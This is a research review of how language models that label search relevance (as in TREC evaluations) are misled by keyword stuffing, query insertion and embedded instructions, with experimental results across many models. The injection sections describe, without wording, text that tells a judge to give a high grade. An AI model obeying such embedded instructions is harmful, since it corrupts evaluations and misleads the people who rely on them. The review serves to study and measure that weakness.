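# How keyword stuffing and embedded instructions mislead language models that judge search relevance

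## How relevance is judged and how a document can mislead the judge

Search engine developers usually test whether a change improves results by running the old and new versions on the same queries and scoring both against a set of labels. Each label records how relevant one document is to one query. People wrote these labels for decades, but since about 2023 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have written a growing share of them. A relevance judge is a language model prompted to label how relevant a passage is to a query.

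Some of the mistakes language models make when judging relevance are easy to provoke on purpose. A model may give a worthless passage a good label because the passage repeats the query or contains a sentence addressed to the model. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found most susceptible to some degree.

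### Test collections and the cost of labels

Researchers have evaluated search systems in much the same way since the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s. They build a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries (also called topics) and labels for how relevant documents are to the queries. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judging the Judges* that documents and queries are fairly easy to get, e.g. from a web crawl and a query log. The labels are expensive because somebody has to read the documents.

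Most of the human labels in this literature come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual evaluation campaign run by the US standards institute NIST. Research groups submit ranked results for a common set of queries, and NIST's assessors, some of them retired intelligence analysts, label the documents the systems found. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) describes one such exercise from 1999, with 129 participating systems and only 50 queries. The assessors had more than 86,000 documents to label, which took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document.

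Even so, assessors label only a small part of the collection, the pool of documents that participating systems ranked near the top. Researchers generally treat everything outside the pool as irrelevant. The TREC Deep Learning tracks (TREC DL) supplied the queries and passages for most experiments on misleading text. Their newer collection holds about 138 million passages, and in 2021 the money ran out before assessors had found a reasonably complete set of the relevant ones. The following year, as Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*, assessors dropped any query for which at least half of the first 100 passages were relevant. They also labelled only one passage from each group of near-duplicates, and finished with 76 usable queries.

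Relevance labels can also come from crowd workers, who cost less than trained assessors but make more errors, or from clicks, which cost almost nothing but have their own biases. Rahmani and colleagues list language models as a fourth source.

### The four grades

TREC DL assessors choose among four grades, and almost every experiment on relevance judges has adopted the same scale.

| Grade | Name | Meaning | In binary scoring |
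|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | The passage is about the query and gives the exact answer | Relevant |
| 2 | Highly relevant | There is some answer, but it is unclear or buried in other material | Relevant |
| 1 | Related | The passage is on the topic but does not answer the query | Not relevant |
| 0 | Irrelevant | The passage has nothing to do with the query | Not relevant |

Some measures need a binary label, relevant or not relevant. For passages, TREC DL counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant and grades 0 and 1 as not relevant. (For whole documents, the 2022 track also counted grade 1 as relevant.) This threshold matters when comparing experiments. If misleading text raises a passage's grade from 0 to 1, the change counts as an error in a study where the expected grade is 0, but not in a study that uses binary labels.

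### One call to a relevance judge

Suppose that the query is "how long do cooked lentils keep in the fridge" and that the passage comes from a page on local history. The evaluator's software fills both into a template and sends the result to the model. With the simplest template in common use, which Alaofi and colleagues call the basic prompt, the input looks roughly like this:

> Say how relevant the passage is to the query, using this scale: (the four grades and their definitions).
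>
> Query: how long do cooked lentils keep in the fridge
>
> Passage: The harbour tram opened in 1903 and carried brickworkers across town until the council closed the line in 1957.
>
> Answer with a number only.

The correct answer is 0. The software stores whatever number the model returns as the label for this pair, then sends the next pair. Evaluators normally set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model returns its most probable answer. Each call is independent, whereas human assessors may shift their standards after seeing a very good or very bad document.

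Longer prompts keep the same parts and add steps. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built *UMBRELA*, an open-source relevance judge modelled on the one used by Microsoft's Bing. Its prompt instructs the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, measure how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then give a final score without writing out any reasoning. Alaofi and colleagues used two longer prompts besides the basic one. Their rationale prompt requires an explanation before the score. Their utility prompt, adapted from a Microsoft design, instructs the model to imagine that it is writing a report and could use the passage as a source.

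A model judge often has less information than a TREC assessor traditionally had. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) notes that TREC topics usually include a description and a narrative, while model judges by default receive only the query. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a query about the Hubble telescope's achievements, where the narrative rules out pages that discuss only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs. A judge without the narrative has to guess this. The TREC DL queries of 2021 and 2022 have neither a description nor a narrative, so in experiments on them the model can compare the passage only with the wording of the query.

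The more serious difficulty is that the passage comes from whoever published the page, and nobody has necessarily checked it. The evaluator wrote the scale and the instructions, but the model receives them and the passage as one continuous text. The word "Passage" shows where the document begins, and the template that Thomas and colleagues tested on TREC data puts a marker before and after the page. These markers are also just text, so they cannot guarantee that the model will ignore an instruction between them.

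### Four ways to alter the passage

The lentil query can illustrate the four manipulations that researchers have tested. The instruction row describes the added text without giving a wording.

| Manipulation | Starting passage | Example after the change | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query injection | Irrelevant | The harbour tram opened in 1903 **how long do cooked lentils keep in the fridge** and carried brickworkers across town | 0 |
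| Keyword injection | Irrelevant | The harbour **lentils** tram opened in 1903 and carried **fridge** brickworkers **cooked** across town | 0 |
| Instruction injection | Irrelevant | The tram passage, plus a sentence which asserts that it answers the query or orders the model to give a high grade | 0 |
| Sentence injection | Relevant | Cooked lentils keep for three to five days in the fridge. **The harbour tram opened in 1903.** | Open to argument, see below |

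Keyword stuffing means adding query words to a text so that it looks relevant. Two forms are query injection, which inserts the whole query as one string, and keyword injection, which inserts its words separately. The details vary between experiments, so two results for "keyword injection" may describe rather different texts. Alaofi and colleagues scattered every word of the query at random positions, including words such as "how" and "in". Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, left such words out and inserted the others up to three times at the start, middle or end of the passage.

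Instruction injection covers both commands and plain assertions. Alaofi and colleagues used an assertion: they placed in front of the passage a sentence that copied the scale's own definition of grade 3. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, group the manipulations into instruction-based and content-based ones, which helps show why they might work for different reasons. An injected instruction exploits the fact that the evaluator's orders and the document share one input. A stuffed query contains no orders and instead adds matching words to the passage the model is supposed to treat as evidence. Matching words are ordinarily good evidence of relevance, since a passage that answers a question about lentils will most likely mention lentils. The model's mistake is to rely on them without checking whether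 the passage also contains an answer.

Alaofi and colleagues call their procedure a gullibility test. They add misleading text to a passage known to be irrelevant, or to a string of random words, and check whether the model's label rises above 0. The correct label is still 0, so no human has to judge the altered passage again.

Sentence injection instead starts with a passage that answers the query and adds unrelated material. An advertiser or a propagandist might do this to get their message shown alongside a good answer. The correct label is less obvious here. The lentil passage still contains the exact answer, but it is no longer devoted to the query, and the definition of grade 2 explicitly allows for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information". Read literally, that definition makes 2 defensible and 3 too high. Tamber and Lin measure the attacker's success with S@3, the share of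 manipulated passages that receive a 3, and S@2+, the share that receive a 2 or a 3. Both rates count clear errors for query and keyword injection, but S@3 is the better evidence for sentence injection because S@2+ also counts labels of 2, which the scale permits.

### Keyword stuffing before language models

Keyword stuffing is about as old as commercial web search. Early engines relied heavily on how often the words of a query occurred in a page, so site owners repeated popular search terms at the foot of the page, in metadata that visitors never saw, or in text of the same colour as the background. Search engines later limited the credit for repetition, took account of links from other sites, and trained classifiers to recognise spam. Tamber and Lin cite work from 2005 and 2011 on these older manipulations and argue that it is still important to test modern systems against them. Language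 models do not simply count words, but whether they are immune to keyword stuffing depends on the model and the prompt, and has to be measured.

### Measures of agreement and of ranking

Four measures recur in the experiments. Two of them compare individual labels.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the judge's label and the correct or human label. In a gullibility test, the correct label is always 0, so MAE is the judge's average label, from 0 (never misled) to 3 (always misled completely).

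The other two measures concern search systems. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) scores a ranked list by adding up the labels of its documents, with less credit for documents further down, and dividing by the total for the best possible order:

$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}, \qquad \text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *rel<sub>i</sub>* is the label of the document at rank *i*, *k* is the number of top results scored, and IDCG is the DCG of the ideal order. If a system returns three passages with labels 0, 3 and 2, its DCG is 0 + 3/1.585 + 2/2 = 2.89. The ideal order 3, 2, 0 would give 4.26, so the system's nDCG@3 is 0.68, assuming the collection contains no other relevant passage. Some researchers replace *rel<sub>i</sub>* with 2<sup>*rel<sub>i</sub>*</sup> − 1, which gives a 3 much more weight than a 2. In both versions a passage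 with label 1 earns some credit, although binary scoring would count it as irrelevant.

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two evaluations rank the same systems. It is the share of system pairs that both evaluations put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical.

### How model judging spread

Faggioli and colleagues ran one of the earliest pilots in January and February 2023. They had GPT-3.5 relabel the TREC DL 2021 pool, which has more than 10,000 query-passage pairs. They put the cost at about one cent per label, compared with 25 cents per human label in a project of similar scope. Agreement with the human assessors was modest, with a kappa of 0.26 on binary labels, but the system that ranked first under the human labels also ranked first under the model's.

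Thomas and colleagues disclosed in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing had relied on language models, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline metrics since late 2022. They reported that GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much as typical crowd workers and had ten times their throughput. It also agreed with the preferences of real searchers more often than Microsoft's own employees did. Every week, trained assessors relabelled a sample of the model's recent output, and a team investigated any change in the pattern of disagreement.

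Bing's version of GPT-4 was not public, so UMBRELA's release in June 2024 mattered to academic researchers because it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which anyone could pay to use. On the Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2023, UMBRELA's grades for individual passages often differed from those of human assessors, with a four-grade kappa of only 0.31 to 0.37. But the two sets of grades ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.94, and that order is what most users of a test collection care about.

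TREC adopted UMBRELA that year for a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes answers from documents retrieved by a search system. NIST's assessors labelled 27 topics entirely by hand, while UMBRELA covered all 301. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) compared the rankings of 77 submissions and concluded that the automatic labels could replace the manual ones for comparing systems, though others dispute this. They also found that the model tended to rate documents as more relevant than the assessors did.

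The 2025 edition kept both kinds of label. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports manual retrieval results for 22 of the 105 topics, and automatic labels from an ensemble of models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Queries were now several sentences long, and the track moved to a scale from 0 to 4 based on how many parts of the request a passage covers, so its grades are not comparable with those of TREC DL. Under a rule in the track's prompt, the model should take off one grade for irrelevant extra material and two if there is a lot of it. This rule bears directly on sentence injection, and the basic prompt does not include it.

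The organisers of another TREC 2025 track had planned for NIST's assessors to label answers from a large number of language models. Instead, NIST supplied reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions and GPT-5 graded the responses against them, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026).

No one seems to have published a count of how many evaluations rely on model labels in 2026, so the extent of the practice has to be inferred from examples. In July, Vo and colleagues described model judges as deployed in TREC-style benchmarks and in commercial assessment of search quality. *Still Fresh?* (2026), a benchmark of technical questions, uses Cohere's model Command A to decide which documents support the facts in an answer. UMBRELA has become something of a default. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) used its prompt unchanged with models outside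 the GPT-4 family, and *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) treats it as the standard for comparing other ways of prompting a judge.

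## Where models and people disagree on unaltered passages

Alaofi and colleagues first compared models' relevance judgments with those of NIST's assessors on unaltered passages. The errors they found gave them the idea of injecting query words.

### A comparison on 4,222 passages

The researchers took 53 queries from TREC DL 2021 and 76 from 2022, ran them through seven search systems and kept the top ten passages from each. Two of the systems, including BM25, match words. BM25 scores a document by how often it contains the query's words and how rare those words are. The other five use neural networks, mostly to compare meanings. The researchers then dropped passages without a NIST label, which left 4,222. Each had made at least one system's top ten, so few were far off-topic, but the NIST assessors had judged only 33% of them relevant.

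Nine models from four companies labelled the set, each using the basic, rationale and utility prompts. The models were Claude-3 Haiku and Opus from Anthropic, Command-R and Command-R+ from Cohere, LLaMA3 8B and 70B from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. At mid-2024 prices, one pass with the basic prompt cost $2.63 with LLaMA3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4.

The larger models did well by the usual standard. On binary labels, most of them agreed with NIST about as often as human assessors had agreed with one another in earlier studies, and GPT-4o matched the best of those human results. The comparison is approximate because the earlier studies used other test collections. On the four-grade scale, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed within the range of human agreement with every prompt.

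However, overall agreement does not show the direction of the errors. The table gives results for five of the larger models with the basic prompt. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Passages called relevant | "Relevant" labels NIST agreed with | "Not relevant" labels NIST agreed with | Non-relevant passages called relevant | Relevant passages missed |
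|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% | 77% | 1% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% | 48% | 7% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% | 46% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% | 15% | 33% |

GPT-4 labeled 53 of every 100 passages relevant, and the assessors agreed on 30 of them. It labeled the other 47 not relevant, and the assessors agreed on 43. Alaofi and colleagues conclude that a model's "not relevant" labels are more reliable than its "relevant" labels.

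Part of that gap comes from the mix of passages. Two thirds of them were not relevant, so a judge that labelled at random would be right 67% of the time when it answered "not relevant" and 33% of the time when it answered "relevant". The last two columns avoid this problem because they start from the human label, and they still show that four of the models lean strongly towards "relevant". The exception is GPT-4o, which called almost exactly as many passages relevant as the assessors did, but mainly because its mistakes in the two directions cancelled out. It missed a third of the passages that the assessors considered relevant.

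A model's leniency also depends on the prompt, so it makes little sense to call a model lenient without naming the prompt. When the prompt asked GPT-4 for an explanation before the score, the share of passages it called relevant fell from 53% to 31%. The same prompt lowered the share for Claude-3 Opus from 61% to 50% but raised it for GPT-4o from 32% to 38%.

### Query words in the false positives

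When Alaofi and colleagues read through the disagreements, they noticed that false positives often contained the query's words but nothing useful to the searcher, so they measured the share of the query's words that appeared in each passage. For GPT-4 with the basic prompt, the average was 0.80 in false positives and 0.69 in true negatives, the passages that both the model and the assessor called not relevant. That is a difference of about one word for a nine-word query. The average was higher in false positives for all nine models, with the smallest gap for Claude-3 Haiku (0.75 against 0.70) and the largest for GPT-4. Relevant passages that a model missed also contained fewer query words, on average, than those it recognised.

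GPT-4's false positives contained more of the query than its true positives did (0.80 against 0.74). This can happen because an answer need not repeat the question. For example, "They last three to five days if you chill them" answers the lentil query without using any of its words.

These averages cannot show that the query words caused the errors. A page of lentil recipes that never mentions storage still contains "cooked" and "lentils", and it is much closer to the topic than the history of a tram. A judge that responded only to the topic and ignored wording would still mislabel the recipe page more often than the tram page, so its false positives would contain more query words. This could have happened often in the data, because nearly half of the passages that counted as not relevant had grade 1, which means they were at least on the topic. In other cases the assessor may have been wrong,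 and the passage contained the words because it was relevant. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to add the words without changing the rest of the passage, as the gullibility tests do.

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, looked for the same association in different material and found only a weak one. They used whole Wikipedia articles and 120 queries from INEX, an evaluation campaign whose assessors highlighted the relevant parts of each article in 2009 and 2010. For non-relevant articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100, they compared the BM25 score with the probability of relevance given by Llama-3.1-8B. Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no association, was 0.26 for the 2009 queries and 0.28 for the 2010 queries. They consider this contrary to the findings of Alaofi and colleagues.

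The conflict is probably smaller than that, because the correlation is positive and several features of the test would tend to weaken it. All the articles had ranked high, so their BM25 scores presumably varied less than in a random sample. Llama called about 70% of them relevant, which left few clear rejections for comparison. BM25 also adjusts for document length and the rarity of words, so it doesn't simply measure the share of query words present. And a correlation on unaltered documents, whether weak or strong, can't establish whether the words affect the judgments.

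### Small open models and their confidence

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small models with downloadable weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. The models judged passages from TREC DL 2019 and 2020, using variations on UMBRELA's prompt. On a scale of 0 to 3, they gave a higher label than the human assessor for 45% to 67% of passages and a lower one for 5% to 12%. Most of the inflation was moderate, with non-relevant passages often receiving a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

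When the prompt asked for a binary label instead, the models overrated 19% to 45% of passages. Collecting four-level grades and converting them to binary labels produced less overrating than asking for binary labels directly.

Yu and colleagues describe overrating as a system-wide bias. Here too the mix of passages matters, since nobody can underrate a passage with grade 0. Only about 27% of passages in the 2019 data are relevant, so there are far more chances to overrate than to underrate. The next table corrects for this in the binary results and adds the 2009 figures from Saha and colleagues, whose non-relevant articles are again those ranked in the top 100.

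| Study | Model | Non-relevant items called relevant | Relevant items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 52% | 14% |
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 29% | 28% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B | 28% | 23% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 41% |
| Saha and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 10% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 22% | 39% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 43% |

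By this measure, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B clearly lean towards "relevant", while Llama-3.2-3B and the two OpenAI models lean the other way. Saha and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more conservative, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it included the description and narrative that TREC DL queries lack, and a narrative often gives grounds for rejecting a document. The raw counts still matter to anyone building a test collection. Most of the pool is not relevant, so even Llama-3.2-3B produced more false positives (19% of all passages in 2019) than misses (11%).

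A model's confidence is a poor guide to which passages it has wrongly labelled relevant. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the label it gave. On the 2019 data, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly labelled a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so wrongly. For Qwen the figures were 0.977 and 0.976. Llama had the largest gap, 0.908 against 0.870 on the 2020 data, but even that is too small to help much in separating right labels from wrong ones. An evaluator who sent only the low-confidence labels to a human would miss most of the false positives.

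The researchers also tried pairwise judging, in which the model chooses the more relevant of two passages. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the model's choice changed with the order. Ties made up 24% to 45% of pairs. When a model chose consistently, it picked the passage with the higher human grade 85% to 93% of the time. But nearly a third of the comparisons between one of the best passages for a query and a non-relevant one were ties.

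Yu and colleagues interpret a tie as overrating because the model treats the worse passage as equal to the better one. The model may instead favour whichever passage comes first (or second), regardless of quality. The confidence figures fit this explanation fairly well. In about three quarters of the ties, the model was more than 95% confident in both orders, even though its two answers contradicted each other. If it had rated the passages equal, its confidence should have been close to 50%.

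Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen TREC DL's human labels during training. But memorising those labels would make a model agree with the assessors more, so it cannot explain the disagreement.

### Other collections from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent evidence of over-labelling comes from Brazilian legal documents. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four auditors from the country's federal court of accounts, who knew the documents well, label 812 query-document pairs as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. In February 2026 the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian Portuguese model, label the same pairs.

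All three models used "irrelevant" less often than any of the auditors, who each gave that label to between 57% and 67% of the pairs they judged. With the simpler of two prompts, DeepSeek gave it to 52%, Sabiazinho to 36% and GPT-5-mini to 26%. DeepSeek's labels were on average 0.08 points above the auditors' mean, compared with 0.47 for the other two. Asking the models for a justification first made little difference.

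Because several experts judged each pair, it is possible to set aside cases where a single assessor may have made a mistake. For 360 pairs, every auditor who judged the pair considered it irrelevant. GPT-5-mini still gave 49% of these a higher label, Sabiazinho 38% and DeepSeek 23%. Many of these errors may be mild, since "partially relevant" covered documents that merely mention the topic, much like grade 1 in TREC DL. The auditors could also see each document's title and summary, while the models received only the main text, which may explain some of the disagreement.

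*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports similar leniency in a judge that rates passages on several criteria. The judge's label differed from the human one by at least two grades in 1,009 of 4,412 pairs, and it was higher in 92% of those. Some of the passages that people graded 0 and the judge graded 2 were on topic but left out important details of the query. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a similar pattern when people and models decided which facts about a user were relevant to a request. People selected around 20% of the facts, while models selected 40% to 60%.

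Models disagree with human assessors more on some kinds of query than on others. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) represented query-passage pairs from TREC DL 2019 and 2020 as vectors and grouped similar ones. Within each group, they measured how well labels from GPT-4o, Claude-3 Haiku, Gemini-1.5-flash-8b and Llama-3.1 agreed with the assessors' labels. Disagreement was concentrated in particular groups, and the queries with recurring problems most often asked for definitions, concerned policy or were ambiguous. Where disagreement was greatest, the models missed relevant passages as well as accepting irrelevant ones.

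Ambiguity may explain some of the disagreement between models and people, but by itself it doesn't explain why the models mostly err by grading too high. It is also a poor explanation for errors on the 360 pairs in the Brazilian data on which the auditors agreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human coders on general text-labelling tasks from 14 studies and found that models disagreed with people mainly on texts that also divided people. Relevance labels can divide people too. In the Brazilian data, 18% of pairs received the lowest grade from one auditor and the highest from another. One query asked only for the "rules of procedure", which could mean the court's own rules, those of its training institute or the many acts amending them.

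The pattern recurs in 2026, though not in every model. The newest models compared date from August 2025 to January 2026, and the results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

### Word matching by human assessors

Alaofi and colleagues caution that word matching may affect people as well as models, and cite three studies as evidence. Only one of the three supports the claim at all directly. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008) compared specialists with general assessors on queries that require expert knowledge, such as programming and biomedical questions. The generalists gave shallower and less accurate ratings, disagreed more about what the queries meant, and often appeared to give up and rely on surface features such as matching keywords. These errors seem much like a language model's, but the generalists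 were working outside their field, so the study is weaker evidence about a NIST assessor judging an everyday question.

In *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*, Han, Maddalena and colleagues (2020) interviewed crowd workers, recorded their clicks and keystrokes, and found shortcut patterns that helped efficient workers finish sooner and earn more per hour. Hurried workers may well scan for the query's words, but fast workers don't necessarily do so, so this is only indirect evidence that people judge relevance by matching words.

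The remaining study, if anything, supports the opposite conclusion. In *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) tracked people's eye movements while they assessed documents. Readers formed a preliminary judgment and then read on with it in mind. Features unrelated to the query were better predictors of where they looked than features based on it. However, where people look is a different measure from the label they give, and a reader could be swayed by a matching word after only a brief glance.

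Knowing how much more easily the models are misled than the assessors they replace would require a human error rate on the same altered passages. Alaofi and colleagues did not measure one, and no one else appears to have published such a test. A person would presumably notice a question inserted into a string of random words, but it is much harder to guess whether a crowd worker paid by the task would notice one in a fluent passage on a related topic.

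## Experiments that insert query words into passages with no answer

One passage that GPT-4 wrongly judged relevant to the query "business architect role definition" consists of questions and headings about business architects. It contains the exact words of the query but never defines the role. Alaofi and colleagues suspected that the matching words alone had caused the error, and they devised their keyword gullibility tests to check this.

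### Random words and rejected passages

The researchers inserted query words into two kinds of text. For each of the 53 queries from TREC DL 2021, they strung together 100 random words from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from the 1960s. They also sampled real passages from the 2021 and 2022 tracks that both the NIST assessor and the model had judged irrelevant, 50 for each of the 27 combinations of model and prompt.

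They then inserted the query at random, either whole or word by word. The correct label is still 0.

One example uses the query "where does the welsh language originate from". The original passage is the opening of a Wikipedia article on the surname Welsh, which traces the name to an Anglo-Saxon term for the Celtic Britons. GPT-4 had rejected it. In the altered version, the question appears in the page's boilerplate, just before "Jump to navigation". Even without the inserted question, the passage is much closer to the query than a string of random words is.

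GPT-4 labelled every random string 0 before the query was inserted. Charts in the conference version of the paper (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) show its labels after the insertion. The first figure in each table cell is the share of texts GPT-4 labelled above 0. The figure in brackets is the share it labelled 2 or 3, derived from the charts and the published average errors.

| Base text | Inserted | Basic prompt | Rationale prompt | Utility prompt |
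|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Whole query | 30% (26%) | 17% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
| Random words | Separate words | 26% (8%) | 6% (0%) | 8% (0%) |
| Rejected passage | Whole query | 32% (6%) | 24% (0%) | 40% (6%) |
| Rejected passage | Separate words | 46% (6%) | 20% (0%) | 40% (2%) |

The most alarming result is in the first row, where GPT-4 with the basic prompt rated 14 of 53 random strings (about 26%) perfectly relevant when they contained the whole query. With so few strings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 40%, but even 16% is high for meaningless text.

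GPT-4 mislabelled real passages more often in most of the comparisons, but the wrong label was usually only 1. With the basic prompt and the whole query, it mislabelled the two kinds of text about equally often (30% and 32%), but the errors differed in severity. Alaofi and colleagues consider the extra errors on real passages unsurprising, because each passage is coherent and had been retrieved for the query by a search system.

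A label of 1 is also easier to defend for these passages, since some assessors might call the surname article "related" with or without the inserted question. A string of random words, by contrast, is not perfectly relevant under any reading of the scale. The label for these passages still changed when the query was inserted, so the insertion influenced the judge.

The test of rejected passages also lacks a control. The researchers chose passages that the model had labelled 0, so the labels could only rise. If some passages were close to the border between 0 and 1, almost any edit might have raised their label. Inserting a different query of the same length would have shown how often this happens. The problem is much less serious for the random strings, since nonsense is unlikely to be a borderline case.

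### Prompt and length

GPT-4 was much harder to mislead when the prompt required an explanation before the score. It still gave some labels of 1, but none of the 206 altered texts got a 2 or a 3, so the keyword tests did not mislead it on a binary scale. Writing an explanation may help because the model has to state what the answer is, and here there is none. However, the rationale prompt differs from the basic one in other ways, such as casting the model as an expert judge and telling it to use its own knowledge and common sense. These differences may account for some of the improvement.

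The utility prompt worked well on random words but not on real passages, where 40% of the labels were above 0. This may be partly because the prompt tells the model to give at least a 1 if it would use any of the passage's information in a report on the topic, and a passage on a related subject can easily meet that standard. But GPT-4 had rejected the same passages with the same prompt before the query words were inserted, so the insertions evidently helped raise the labels.

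Alaofi and colleagues also tried random strings of 200 and 400 words, again with a single copy of the query. They found no consistent pattern across the models, but GPT-4 made more errors as the strings grew longer, even though the query made up a smaller share of the text. They did not report detailed figures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Differences between the nine models

The next table gives the mean absolute error for every model, which here is simply its average label, across the three prompts.

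| Model | Random words, whole query | Random words, separate words | Rejected passage, whole query | Rejected passage, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 0.79 | 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.01 |
| Command-R+ | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
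| Claude-3 Haiku | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o was the only model that no random string misled. Each of its averages for random words covers 159 labels, so even one label of 1 would have shown up as 0.01. On real passages, its average label was 0.16 when the whole query was inserted. That means it was misled on about 24 of 150 passages if every wrong label was a 1, or fewer if some were higher.

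All nine models did worse on real passages than on random words, but by very different amounts. When the whole query was inserted, Claude-3 Haiku's average rose from 0.05 on random words to 0.82 on real passages, while the averages of GPT-4 and LLaMA3 70B hardly changed. Haiku seems to have detected that the random strings were nonsense, although the comparison is a little uncertain because 20% of its answers for those strings contained no usable label.

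For six of the nine models, inserting the whole query into random strings raised the relevance labels more than inserting its words separately. There was no such tendency with real passages. This may be because the query is the only intelligible phrase in a random string, so nothing else indicates what the text is about. The sentences in a real passage already have a topic, so the order of the inserted words may matter less.

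Larger models did not reliably do better. LLaMA3 70B did worse than LLaMA3 8B in all four tests, with a higher average, and GPT-4 did worse than the older and cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo on random words. But Cohere's larger model, Command-R+, did better than Command-R throughout.

The figures for real passages are not strictly comparable between models, because each model labelled a different set of passages, those it had itself rejected. GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA3 8B rejected so few that the researchers could not always find 50. The passages these lenient models did reject were probably far from the topic, which should make the test easier. GPT-4o rejected many more passages, presumably including some that were closer to relevant, and still had the lowest error. Its advantage may therefore be larger than the table shows.

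Evaluators can only partly avoid easily misled judges by choosing one that agrees well with people. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between Cohen's kappa on unaltered passages and the average error in the keyword tests was −0.68. Combinations that agreed better with NIST tended to be harder to mislead, but differences in kappa account for less than half of the variation in error. The basic prompt in particular did well on kappa but badly in the keyword tests.

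### Almost no effect in a second study

In a similar experiment, Tamber and Lin found that query words rarely misled the judge. They tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B with the basic prompt from Alaofi and colleagues. Their version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, was three months newer than the one in the earlier study.

For each of the 97 queries in TREC DL 2019 and 2020, the researchers took five random passages from MS MARCO, the web collection behind these tracks. They also made five scrambled passages of matching length by drawing random words from the same collection. They added the whole query or its keywords at the start, in the middle or at the end of each passage, and in further tests repeated the addition two or three times at the start. Each setting covers 485 altered passages, so one mislabelled passage is about 0.2% of the total.

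When the whole query was inserted, GPT-4o gave a 2 or a 3 to only one passage across all settings. When keywords were inserted, it gave those scores to at most 1% of passages in any setting. Llama-3.1 was slightly easier to mislead, but it gave a 3 to fewer than 1% of passages in every setting, and a 2 or a 3 to no more than about 5% in all settings but one.

The exception was keywords placed at the end of a scrambled passage, where Llama gave 22.3% of the passages a label of 2 and none a 3. Keywords at the start or in the middle succeeded about 1% of the time. At the end of a real passage they succeeded only 0.8% of the time, so Llama probably wasn't just giving extra weight to the last words it read before the closing instruction. Tamber and Lin point out the anomaly but do not explain it.

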